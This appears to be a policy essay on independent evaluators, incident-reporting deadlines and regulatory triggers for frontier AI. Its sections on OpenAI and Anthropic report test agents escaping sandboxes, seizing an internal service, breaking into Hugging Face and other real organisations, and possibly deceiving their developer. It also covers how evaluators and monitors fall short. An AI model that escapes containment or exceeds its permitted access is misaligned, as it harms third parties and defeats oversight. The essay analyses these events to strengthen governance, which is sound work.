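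Amodei wants Congress to go further, and in November outlined five principles for federal law: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Embedded evaluators were also the first step of a plan Amodei published in September. The second step was for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the third was for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

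A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove the main weakness of Anthropic's arrangement, which is that the company can end it. It would also cover competitors that have never volunteered. Amodei argues that voluntary steps can spread on their own because companies compete for staff who care about safety. Altman's quick promise in September supports this view, but OpenAI's agreements in November were narrower, which suggests that competitors may be more willing to announce similar steps than to take them.

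Amodei runs one of the companies that such a law would regulate, so legislators have reason to check the details with people outside those companies. They would have to decide who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what they may publish. If the law left these decisions to the companies, it would mostly formalise the present system.

### Is METR a meaningful check?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay questions METR's independence and objects to its size and lack of authority. It dates from 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced the terms.

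In discussing independence, Gyges first cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens to use their models. Gyges values these tokens at millions of dollars.

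Gyges also traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR split off from, and a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

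METR publishes its conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction, and it lists many other funders. METR's donors committed around $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could probably survive the loss of any one of them. Its use of free tokens is harder to defend, because it needs access to a model to test it but also uses free tokens for general research and engineering. Under Anthropic's own definition, an independent evaluator doesn't depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. METR could meet that definition more clearly by paying for every token it doesn't need for an evaluation.

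METR's published work gives some evidence of how independent it is in practice. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the evidence in the February report, and in the autumn METR disclosed how close the company's private estimate was to a factor of two. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would have done neither. Yet in each of these reviews, and in those of October 2025 and October 2026, METR agreed with the company that the risk itself was low. That conclusion may have been correct, but a critic would want to see METR reject one of the company's conclusions when doing so would prevent a release.

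Gyges's point about size is partly arithmetic. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. Placing six people in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36, leaving nobody to build new tests.

Six people can't record everything at Anthropic, but they may not need to. METR's autumn team was less than half that size and still examined one threshold in depth. A small team can follow a few important determinations if it chooses them well and the company doesn't steer it away from others. It would struggle to track the many small updates and experiments that may add up to a large gain.

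METR can do least about the objection that it lacks authority. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can send them away if they don't "play nice", whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision. The publication rights that Anthropic announced in October help somewhat, because METR can now warn the public before it leaves, but they don't let it order a test, delay a release or impose a safeguard. An older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had not meant to claim that it was auditing anything or providing meaningful oversight. So METR and Gyges agree on more than the essay's title suggests, and part of the objection is to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors.

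In October, the law scholar Aswad (2026) also questioned, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. For accountability lag, the answer depends on which delay is meant. An evaluator without authority can speed up detection, and can speed up disclosure if it is allowed to publish. The company still makes the determination, and if it does so late, METR can only embarrass it.

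Evaluators can also create security risks. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation with inside access to several frontier developers would be a very attractive target, which is a fair reason for Anthropic to limit what the team sees and to separate it from the rest of METR.

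### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

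The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

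Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the policies and the messages. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in deciding what leaves the company, since an employee who shares a secret with an evaluator can't take it back. Its relationship with METR also continued. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring system less than two weeks later and signed one of the November agreements.

Even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Evaluators often learn where to look from an employee's casual remark, and an employee who fears dismissal will wait for formal approval before making one. This could lengthen the detection delay even if no one refuses an evaluator's request. A contract that lists what employees may not share, and lets them discuss everything else, would reduce uncertainty about what they can say. Anthropic's short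 list of exclusions is an attempt at this, though a list protects employees only if the company applies it the same way when the news is bad.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

In September, before the METR announcement, Anthropic hired Accenture to evaluate its models and test its safeguards from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to 春夏冬. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It considers this the wrong funding model and would prefer pooled or government funding (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), but no such fund exists yet.

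The best field evidence on whether independent monitoring matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit environmental audits to the state regulator and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants.

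| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Checks on the auditor | None added | Independent engineers repeated a random sample of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus scheme in the second year |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from their chimneys. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests the auditors knew what reading a plant needed to pass.

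Auditors in the treatment group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some of them also audited control plants during the same period and reported more truthfully at the treatment plants, so the difference came from the rules rather than from selecting more honest auditors. The treatment plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

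The trial changed several rules at once, so its results can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or repeated readings. Evidence from chimneys in Gujarat also can't be used to predict how many AI evaluations would come out differently, but the incentive is similar. An auditor who depends on a client for the next contract has a reason to find what the client hopes for, and could easily do so when a measurement is "1.97" against a threshold of 2.

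Central payment is the easiest part to transfer. Developers could pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and a public body could use it to hire the evaluators. Random assignment is harder because it needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and several specialise, such as SecureBio in biology and METR in agents. A public body could still choose the team for each of the six companies and move it to another company every few years, but the teams would lose some of the inside knowledge that makes standing access valuable.

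Rechecking readings worked in Gujarat partly because auditors took so many. Suppose an authority rechecks a fifth of all findings and always recognises a false one. An auditor who files ten false findings has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of being caught at least once. An AI evaluator who reviews two risk reports a year and misjudges both has only a 36 percent chance (1 − 0.8^2). Because the evaluator makes so few findings, the authority would have to recheck nearly all of the important ones.

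Independent monitoring would also need a reliable way to measure AI risk. The engineers in Gujarat could put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled method exists for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify or disprove. Two honest teams could therefore examine the same model and disagree, and an authority that punished one of them for inaccuracy might punish the better one. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

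Cotra, who works at METR, would for now put less effort into verifying companies' claims and more into producing evidence. Evaluators should publish as much of it as they can so other scientists can form their own views. Competitors could then learn which safeguards work, and outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Publication would partly substitute for a second evaluator. A company can still object that the most informative evidence would help its competitors, as Anthropic did in November. The evaluator then has to ask for trust on the points where a second opinion would be most useful.

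The regulator in Gujarat could also order heavy polluters to close, which is probably why the dirtiest plants responded most once the auditors' readings became accurate. An honest evaluator at an AI company has no comparable regulator to report to, except perhaps in the EU. In the United States, a finding that a model has crossed a threshold goes first to the company, which decides what its own policy requires.

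## Can mandatory reporting shorten the lag?

An outside evaluator sees only what a company has agreed to show. A reporting duty requires the company to send certain information to an authority by a set date, even if it has not agreed to an outside evaluation. The American state laws differ most visibly in their deadlines for reporting a safety incident, which are 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027. But a short deadline does little to reduce the lag if the reporting period starts late.

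### Four clock starts

The clock for reporting an incident can start when the incident occurs, when someone at the company sees signs that something is wrong (awareness), when the company establishes what happened (discovery), or when it concludes that the incident meets the legal definition (determination). Legislators use these words loosely, so "awareness" in a statute may in practice mean something closer to discovery.

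Suppose an incident happens on day 0. An engineer notices strange network traffic on day 20, the security team works out the cause on day 60, and the company's lawyers conclude on day 90 that the law covers the incident.

| Clock start | Day it starts | Report due under a 15-day rule | Report due under a 3-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 0 | Day 15 | Day 3 |
| Awareness | 20 | Day 35 | Day 23 |
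| Discovery | 60 | Day 75 | Day 63 |
| Determination | 90 | Day 105 | Day 93 |

Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 3 shortens the lag by 12 days, while keeping the 15-day deadline but counting from awareness instead of determination shortens it by 70 days.

An occurrence clock would mainly penalise companies that don't look for incidents, although it looks strictest. On day 15, nobody at this company knows that there is anything to report. An awareness clock produces early reports, many of them false alarms. A determination clock produces fewer and better reports, but the company controls when it starts, as with Anthropic's 30-day rule for special analyses.

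### Securities law and data protection

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. To stop companies from putting off that determination, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. When it adopted the rule, the SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing a board committee's meeting or rewriting internal procedures to allow more time for the assessment. A similar rule for AI could treat a last-minute change to a capability threshold as a sign of delay.

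The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed roughly the first year of these filings. About three quarters came within eight days of discovery, but fewer than one in ten described the incident's material impact. The review could not cover companies that never judged their incidents material, and those are the ones most likely to have delayed.

The EU's data-protection law requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. European regulators consider the organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, so it has time for a short investigation before the 72 hours start. It can send the details in stages.

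A case against Twitter illustrates how such a deadline may cover only a small part of a delay. A flaw in the company's Android app, which made some users' private posts public, dated from November 2014. An outside researcher reported it more than four years later, in late December 2018, and by 3 January 2019 Twitter's American parent company had assessed it as a possible breach under EU law. The Irish subsidiary learned of it on 7 January and notified the Irish regulator the next day. The regulator decided that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, and fined it €450,000 over the notice, which was about two days late.

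The security company Redscan examined 182 breach reports from British organisations in the year before the 72-hour rule took effect. On average, the organisations took 60 days to notice a breach and another 21 to report it. If they had all reported within three days of noticing, the average total delay would have fallen 22 percent, from 81 days to 63. A few very old breaches raise the average, but a reporting deadline wouldn't have helped with those.

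### When did OpenAI know?

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in gives enough dates to try out the different clocks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After a security alert, staff trace the activity to a test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
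| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI published its account ten days after the break-in began and one day after making the connection. A 15-day reporting deadline would therefore have saved no time, even if it had been counted from 11 July.

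If each of the earlier warnings had started a 15-day reporting deadline, a report on the May sighting would have been due on 10 June, a month before the break-in. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, while the break-in was under way. With a 72-hour deadline, reports on all three early warnings would have been due by 8 July, before any agent had entered Hugging Face's systems.

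Those reports might not have prevented anything. The staff who looked into the June alert decided the test did not need to stop, and an official with the same facts might have agreed. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. According to its report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand in early July why it mattered that the agents were communicating with each other.

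It is less clear when the authorities learned of the break-in. Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. By then it had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but gave no date.

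Outside investigators haven't established how much OpenAI knew in May. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July. By the next day, staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The account does not mention notifying any authority.

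The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions. Without the review, they might never have found out.

In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found more runs with internet access that the first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), detection took so long because the company monitored only some high-risk tests as they ran and mostly checked just a sample of transcripts afterwards.

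In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a longer delay. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biological content were off for all the outside contractors who rate and correct the company's models. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to ai.rud.is. The same setting also turned off logging of what the filters would have flagged, so reviewers received no flags from these exchanges. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, it found no worrying misuse.

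The next table applies a 15-day deadline, counted from discovery, to all these cases, on the assumptions that a report to the authorities would have counted as disclosure and that Anthropic discovered the filter gap in the month it ended.

| Case | Occurrence | Discovery | Notice to authorities | Publication | Time a 15-day rule would have saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Date unknown | 21 July | None |
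| Anthropic: first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | Unknown | 30 July | None |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January 2026 | August | Unknown | Early September | At most about 25 days |
| Anthropic: filter gap | May 2025 to April 2026 | April 2026 | Unknown | August | Three to four months |

In the three rows about intrusions, nearly all the delay came before discovery. For Anthropic's April incident, detection took between 85 and 114 days, and publication took another six days. For the January incident, detection took at least six months. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten the time it takes to detect an incident.

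The rule would have saved much time only in the case of the filter gap, and California would not have required anyone to report that as an incident because nobody was harmed. A failed safeguard would make a good trigger because a company can find out in an afternoon whether a filter was on, while it may argue for weeks about whether a model is dangerous. But unless the company also had to test its filters regularly, a report in April or May would still have come eleven months after they stopped working.

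### Why California's clock never started

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't meet it either.

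*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the legal definition of a reportable incident shared by California, New York and Illinois to a break-in at a real company by OpenAI's agents during a test. Only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply, since the others require actual harm. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, but they may just have used every means available to solve their task. The exemption for tests designed to provoke such deception probably doesn't apply, because this test measured hacking skill and wasn't meant to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show a materially greater catastrophic risk, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

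A company can't answer such questions until it has investigated, and Arnold and Llerena object that reporting shouldn't depend on information that reports are supposed to produce. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They would also include any unexpected event that reveals advanced abilities in biology or cybersecurity, or a failure of security. In the most urgent cases, a company could send a short notice immediately and a full report after dealing with the problem.

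OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a stronger law might help prevent a catastrophe but could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. The concern about competitors is reasonable, because a large company can afford a reporting department more easily than a small one. But it is a better argument for exempting small developers than for keeping the definition narrow.

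The state had no incident report to rely on, so it had to investigate. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs before the break-in, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that every major AI company faces it. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are accurate, the state still lacked a full list of incidents almost four months after the public learned of the most serious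 one.

### Reports that don't need an incident

Routine reports could reveal a capability before it causes an incident, which incident reports can't do. A developer could send an authority the same set of figures every month or quarter: scores on internal tests (including those of unreleased models), the share of its research that AI carries out, and the computation it has used. It would send them whether or not anyone had concluded that a model was dangerous.

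California already has one routine report, a summary of risks from internal use, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* lists as due every three months. But companies summarise "any assessment" they have made, so a company that makes no assessment may have nothing to send. A duty to report figures would close this gap.

Such figures might have helped with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR later estimated that progress had been faster since October 2025. With quarterly reports, an authority would have had test scores from the end of December, March and June by early July. The scores could have prompted questions in the spring, when Anthropic's published position was that progress had been fairly steady. Three sets of scores would not have proved a doubling, since METR's own interval was still wide in late October.

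The authority would also have to understand what it received. Carmakers in the United States have sent the federal road safety agency early-warning data every quarter since 2003, including warranty repairs, customer complaints, and claims about deaths and injuries. Congress created this system after a series of fatal tyre failures, but the agency still missed a defective ignition switch in small General Motors cars. The switch could slip out of position during driving, cutting the engine's power and disabling the airbags.

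In 2007 an official at the US road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed an investigation after noticing a pattern of airbags failing to inflate in GM cars. The evidence included 29 complaints, 14 reports from the manufacturer and four fatal crashes. A panel decided against investigating because the cars didn't stand out from similar models. The agency also had a state trooper's report on a fatal crash that suggested a link between the ignition switch and the airbags, but nobody followed it up. GM began recalling the cars more than six years later, in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. A government audit in 2015 found that the agency did not properly verify manufacturers' data or follow standard statistical practice when analysing it.

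GM also reported late. Under the determination clock for carmakers, a company must report a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. Federal prosecutors concluded that some GM staff had known of the danger since about the spring of 2012, so the company took more than a year and a half to report it. For years, its engineers had classified the stalling as an inconvenience to customers rather than a safety problem. AI developers could make a similar mistake in good faith. An authority that collected only general test scores could also miss an important change, as with Anthropic's Model 2.

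### Lower penalties for companies that report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explain how an authority can get offenders to report themselves. Let s be the penalty for a violation and p the probability that the authority finds out without help. An offender who keeps quiet expects to pay p × s on average. If the authority charges those who confess a smaller penalty r, confessing is cheaper when

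r < p × s

Suppose the penalty is $1 million and the chance of detection is 20 percent. A company that keeps quiet expects to pay $200,000, so it does better to confess if the penalty for confessing is $190,000. A company thinking about breaking the rule still expects to pay nearly as much as before, so the lower penalty barely weakens deterrence. The authority saves the cost of investigating those who confess, and cautious offenders avoid the risk of a much larger penalty.

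The argument depends on a real chance of detection. If that chance is 1 percent, the company has reason to confess only if the reduced penalty is below $10,000, and if there is no chance of detection, even a full pardon gives it no reason to confess. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found the same dependence in practice, as American companies were more likely to disclose their own environmental violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them.

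AI companies also risk their reputations. If publicity costs a company k however the incident comes out, then even with a full pardon it gains from reporting only when k < p × (s + k), or

p > k / (s + k)

With California's maximum penalty of $1 million and a reputational loss of $9 million, the company would report only if it thought the chance of detection was above 90 percent. With a penalty of $600 million, about the EU's maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover, it would report if it thought the chance was above 1.5 percent. A promise of leniency therefore works much better when the full penalty is large.

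The events of 2026 fit this theory only in part. OpenAI faced a high chance of detection, since Hugging Face was already investigating. Anthropic faced a much lower chance and published anyway. It may have expected the incidents to come out eventually, cared about its staff's opinion, or thought it right to publish. A company can also look good by confessing just after a competitor has confessed to something worse, but legislators can't count on that happening again.

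### Companies that would rather not look

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders know what they have done, but an AI company may not know it has something to report. If the duty to report starts at discovery, a company that never checks its records has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena point out the same problem with risk assessments. If only an assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company has an incentive to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

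One remedy is to penalise a company for incidents it should have found. Suppose a search of old test records costs c and has a probability q of turning up a reportable incident. A company that doesn't search expects to pay q × p × s, while one that searches and reports pays c + q × r. Searching is cheaper when

c < q × (p × s − r)

If q is 20 percent, p is 30 percent, the full penalty is $1 million and the reduced one is $100,000, the right-hand side is $40,000, enough to pay an engineer for a couple of months at most. If both penalties were a hundred times larger, the company could spend up to $4 million on the search without losing money.

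Legislators could also require the search directly, for example by making developers check the logs of every high-risk test within a fixed number of days. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in about two days once it decided to, so the effort required doesn't explain why it had not looked earlier. The law would still need to set a standard for how well developers search, because Anthropic's quick search missed the January incident.

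### Employees who report

Employees can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspectors can. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* Employees exposed 17 percent of them and the SEC only 7 percent. Money made a difference, as employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim part of what the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

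California's frontier AI law protects whistleblowers but doesn't reward them. Developers may not punish staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. An engineer outside the safety teams who sees strange traffic may not be covered by these protections, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation. In the EU, people can report anonymously to the AI Office through an online tool, and the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

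Whistleblowers could help most when a company is slow to determine that a system has crossed a threshold. An employee may know that colleagues consider the threshold crossed months before the company reaches that conclusion. But if the company can defend its position as reasonable, there may be no breach to report, and an employee who wrongly reports one risks dismissal. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed may have made that risk more vivid, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

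### Too many reports, and leaks

A broad reporting duty could give an authority more reports than it can review. European data-protection regulators received an average of 363 breach notices a day in the year to January 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper. In Anthropic's wider search, an automatic first scan flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for closer review, but the four incidents involved only seven runs. At that rate, a law requiring a report for every sign of unexpected internet access would produce about 1.3 million reports for each run involved in an incident.

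Most of that sorting has to happen inside the company, which again raises the question of who decides. A workable trigger would probably fall between a suspicious log entry and a proven catastrophe. It could be any confirmed case of a model entering a system without permission. OpenAI would then file a short notice for each of its 80 or so losses of control, and one official could read them all in a week. The official could ask for full reports on the worst cases and a sample of the others, to check that the company wasn't playing them down.

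The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also recommends that the state ensure developers report enough about serious incidents. The law's first year provides little experience to build on. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The number of reports is not public, and a low number could mean that companies had few incidents, that the definition excluded most of them, or that companies didn't report them.

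Companies also worry, with some reason, that a full incident report could leak and help criminals repeat an attack. California keeps the reports out of its public records. But Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from passing on what they learn about internal models, since the federal government is better placed to deal with threats to national security. A first notice needs very little sensitive information. It could give the date, the model, the safeguard that failed and whether the danger continues, and leave out the technical details until the company has fixed the flaw.

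## Can duties begin before a capability is confirmed?

Duties can begin before a capability is confirmed if legislators tie them to something known sooner, such as training compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it can test a model only once the model exists and report an incident only after it happens. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time". An early duty rests on weaker evidence, so it will sometimes fall on models that turn out to be harmless.

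### Compute thresholds

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes the fullest case for compute thresholds. Training a model requires compute, and more compute generally makes a model more capable. Developers work out the amount while planning a training run, and outsiders can check it afterwards because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Large runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Test results lack most of these advantages, since two competent evaluators can use different methods and reach different answers. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want to use the threshold as a filter to prompt closer scrutiny. Ansari, whose proposals concern the use of models after training, would also keep it for that purpose.

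A compute filter works only if capability rises with compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, but only about a third of the variation across all the models.

Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency got 41 times as much out of each operation as a model at the 10th. In this data, ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so a 41-fold gain in efficiency raises them by 0.79 × log₁₀(41), or about 1.3. That is enough to lift a score from 50 percent to 78 percent with no extra compute.

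The data end in March 2025, and the link between training compute and performance has since had at least one prominent exception. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods for the later stages of training let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the compute for initial training. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned to use these methods at full scale.

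A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. First, more models cross it each year, because the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. About 30 public models had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by April 2025, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Second, the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, by the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). If that continues, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and 4.6 × 10^22 in three years. The threshold would then cover many unremarkable models and miss small ones with the ability that worried legislators.

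Developers may also learn to spread a large run over many small computing clusters that nobody monitors. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses possible responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. However, a competent adversary might evade the providers' checks.

One alternative is a compute threshold that rises with the largest training run. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, it would apply to a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. But a model would drop out of scope whenever a competitor trained a much bigger one, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. A developer might also not know how large its competitors' runs are.

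The European Commission can change the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A higher threshold would relieve companies with ordinary models but do nothing about small, efficient ones.

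### Company-level triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the developer instead of the model. In their sample wording, the duties apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

They argue that training compute is becoming hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether it includes failed runs and the computation used to generate training data, and how to treat a small model whose design came from a large, regulated one. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. A developer's budget covers all such work, as well as experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's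 *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

Under this approach, a developer might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or deploying. Nobody would need to decide whether an update had created a "new" model, and the duty would cover unreleased models from the start. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject dangerous capabilities as the trigger for duties because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

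Spending is also fairly easy to check, and the leading companies are far above the threshold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, or about $1 billion every nine days. In all of 2023 it spent only $433 million, so the rule might not have covered it that year, even though it was already training frontier models.

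A company could try to split its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that there are too few frontier developers for such a trick to go unnoticed. They worry more that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was only six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer for models behind the frontier.

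A spending trigger also does not indicate when a particular ability will appear. It suits duties that a large company can meet all the time, such as reporting and admitting inspectors. Expensive safeguards against a particular danger still need a separate trigger.

### Early-warning thresholds

A developer can set a threshold below the dangerous level and start preparing when a model reaches it, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. The margin between the two levels has to cover all the progress that can occur before the safeguards work. In the worst case, a model crosses the warning level just after a test. The next test comes T days later, evaluators and managers take r days to reach a conclusion, and engineers take s days to install the safeguards. If ability doubles every d days, the dangerous level must be at least

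2^((T + r + s)/d)

times the warning level.

Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 160 hours, reaching a conclusion takes 14 days, and installing safeguards takes 60 days. Suppose also that time horizons double every 110 days, which is close to the recent rate. The last column allows for tests that understate the horizon by a factor of 2.3, because such measurements may have a systematic error that large.

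| Days between tests | Margin needed | Warning level | Warning level allowing for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 5.0 times | 32 hours | 14 hours |
| 90 | 2.8 times | 57 hours | 25 hours |
| 30 | 1.9 times | 83 hours | 36 hours |

GPT-6 Astra, which can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, would already exceed every level in the last column. Testing more often allows a narrower margin, and so does building safeguards in advance. If the company could switch its safeguards on within a week, monthly tests would need a margin of only 1.4.

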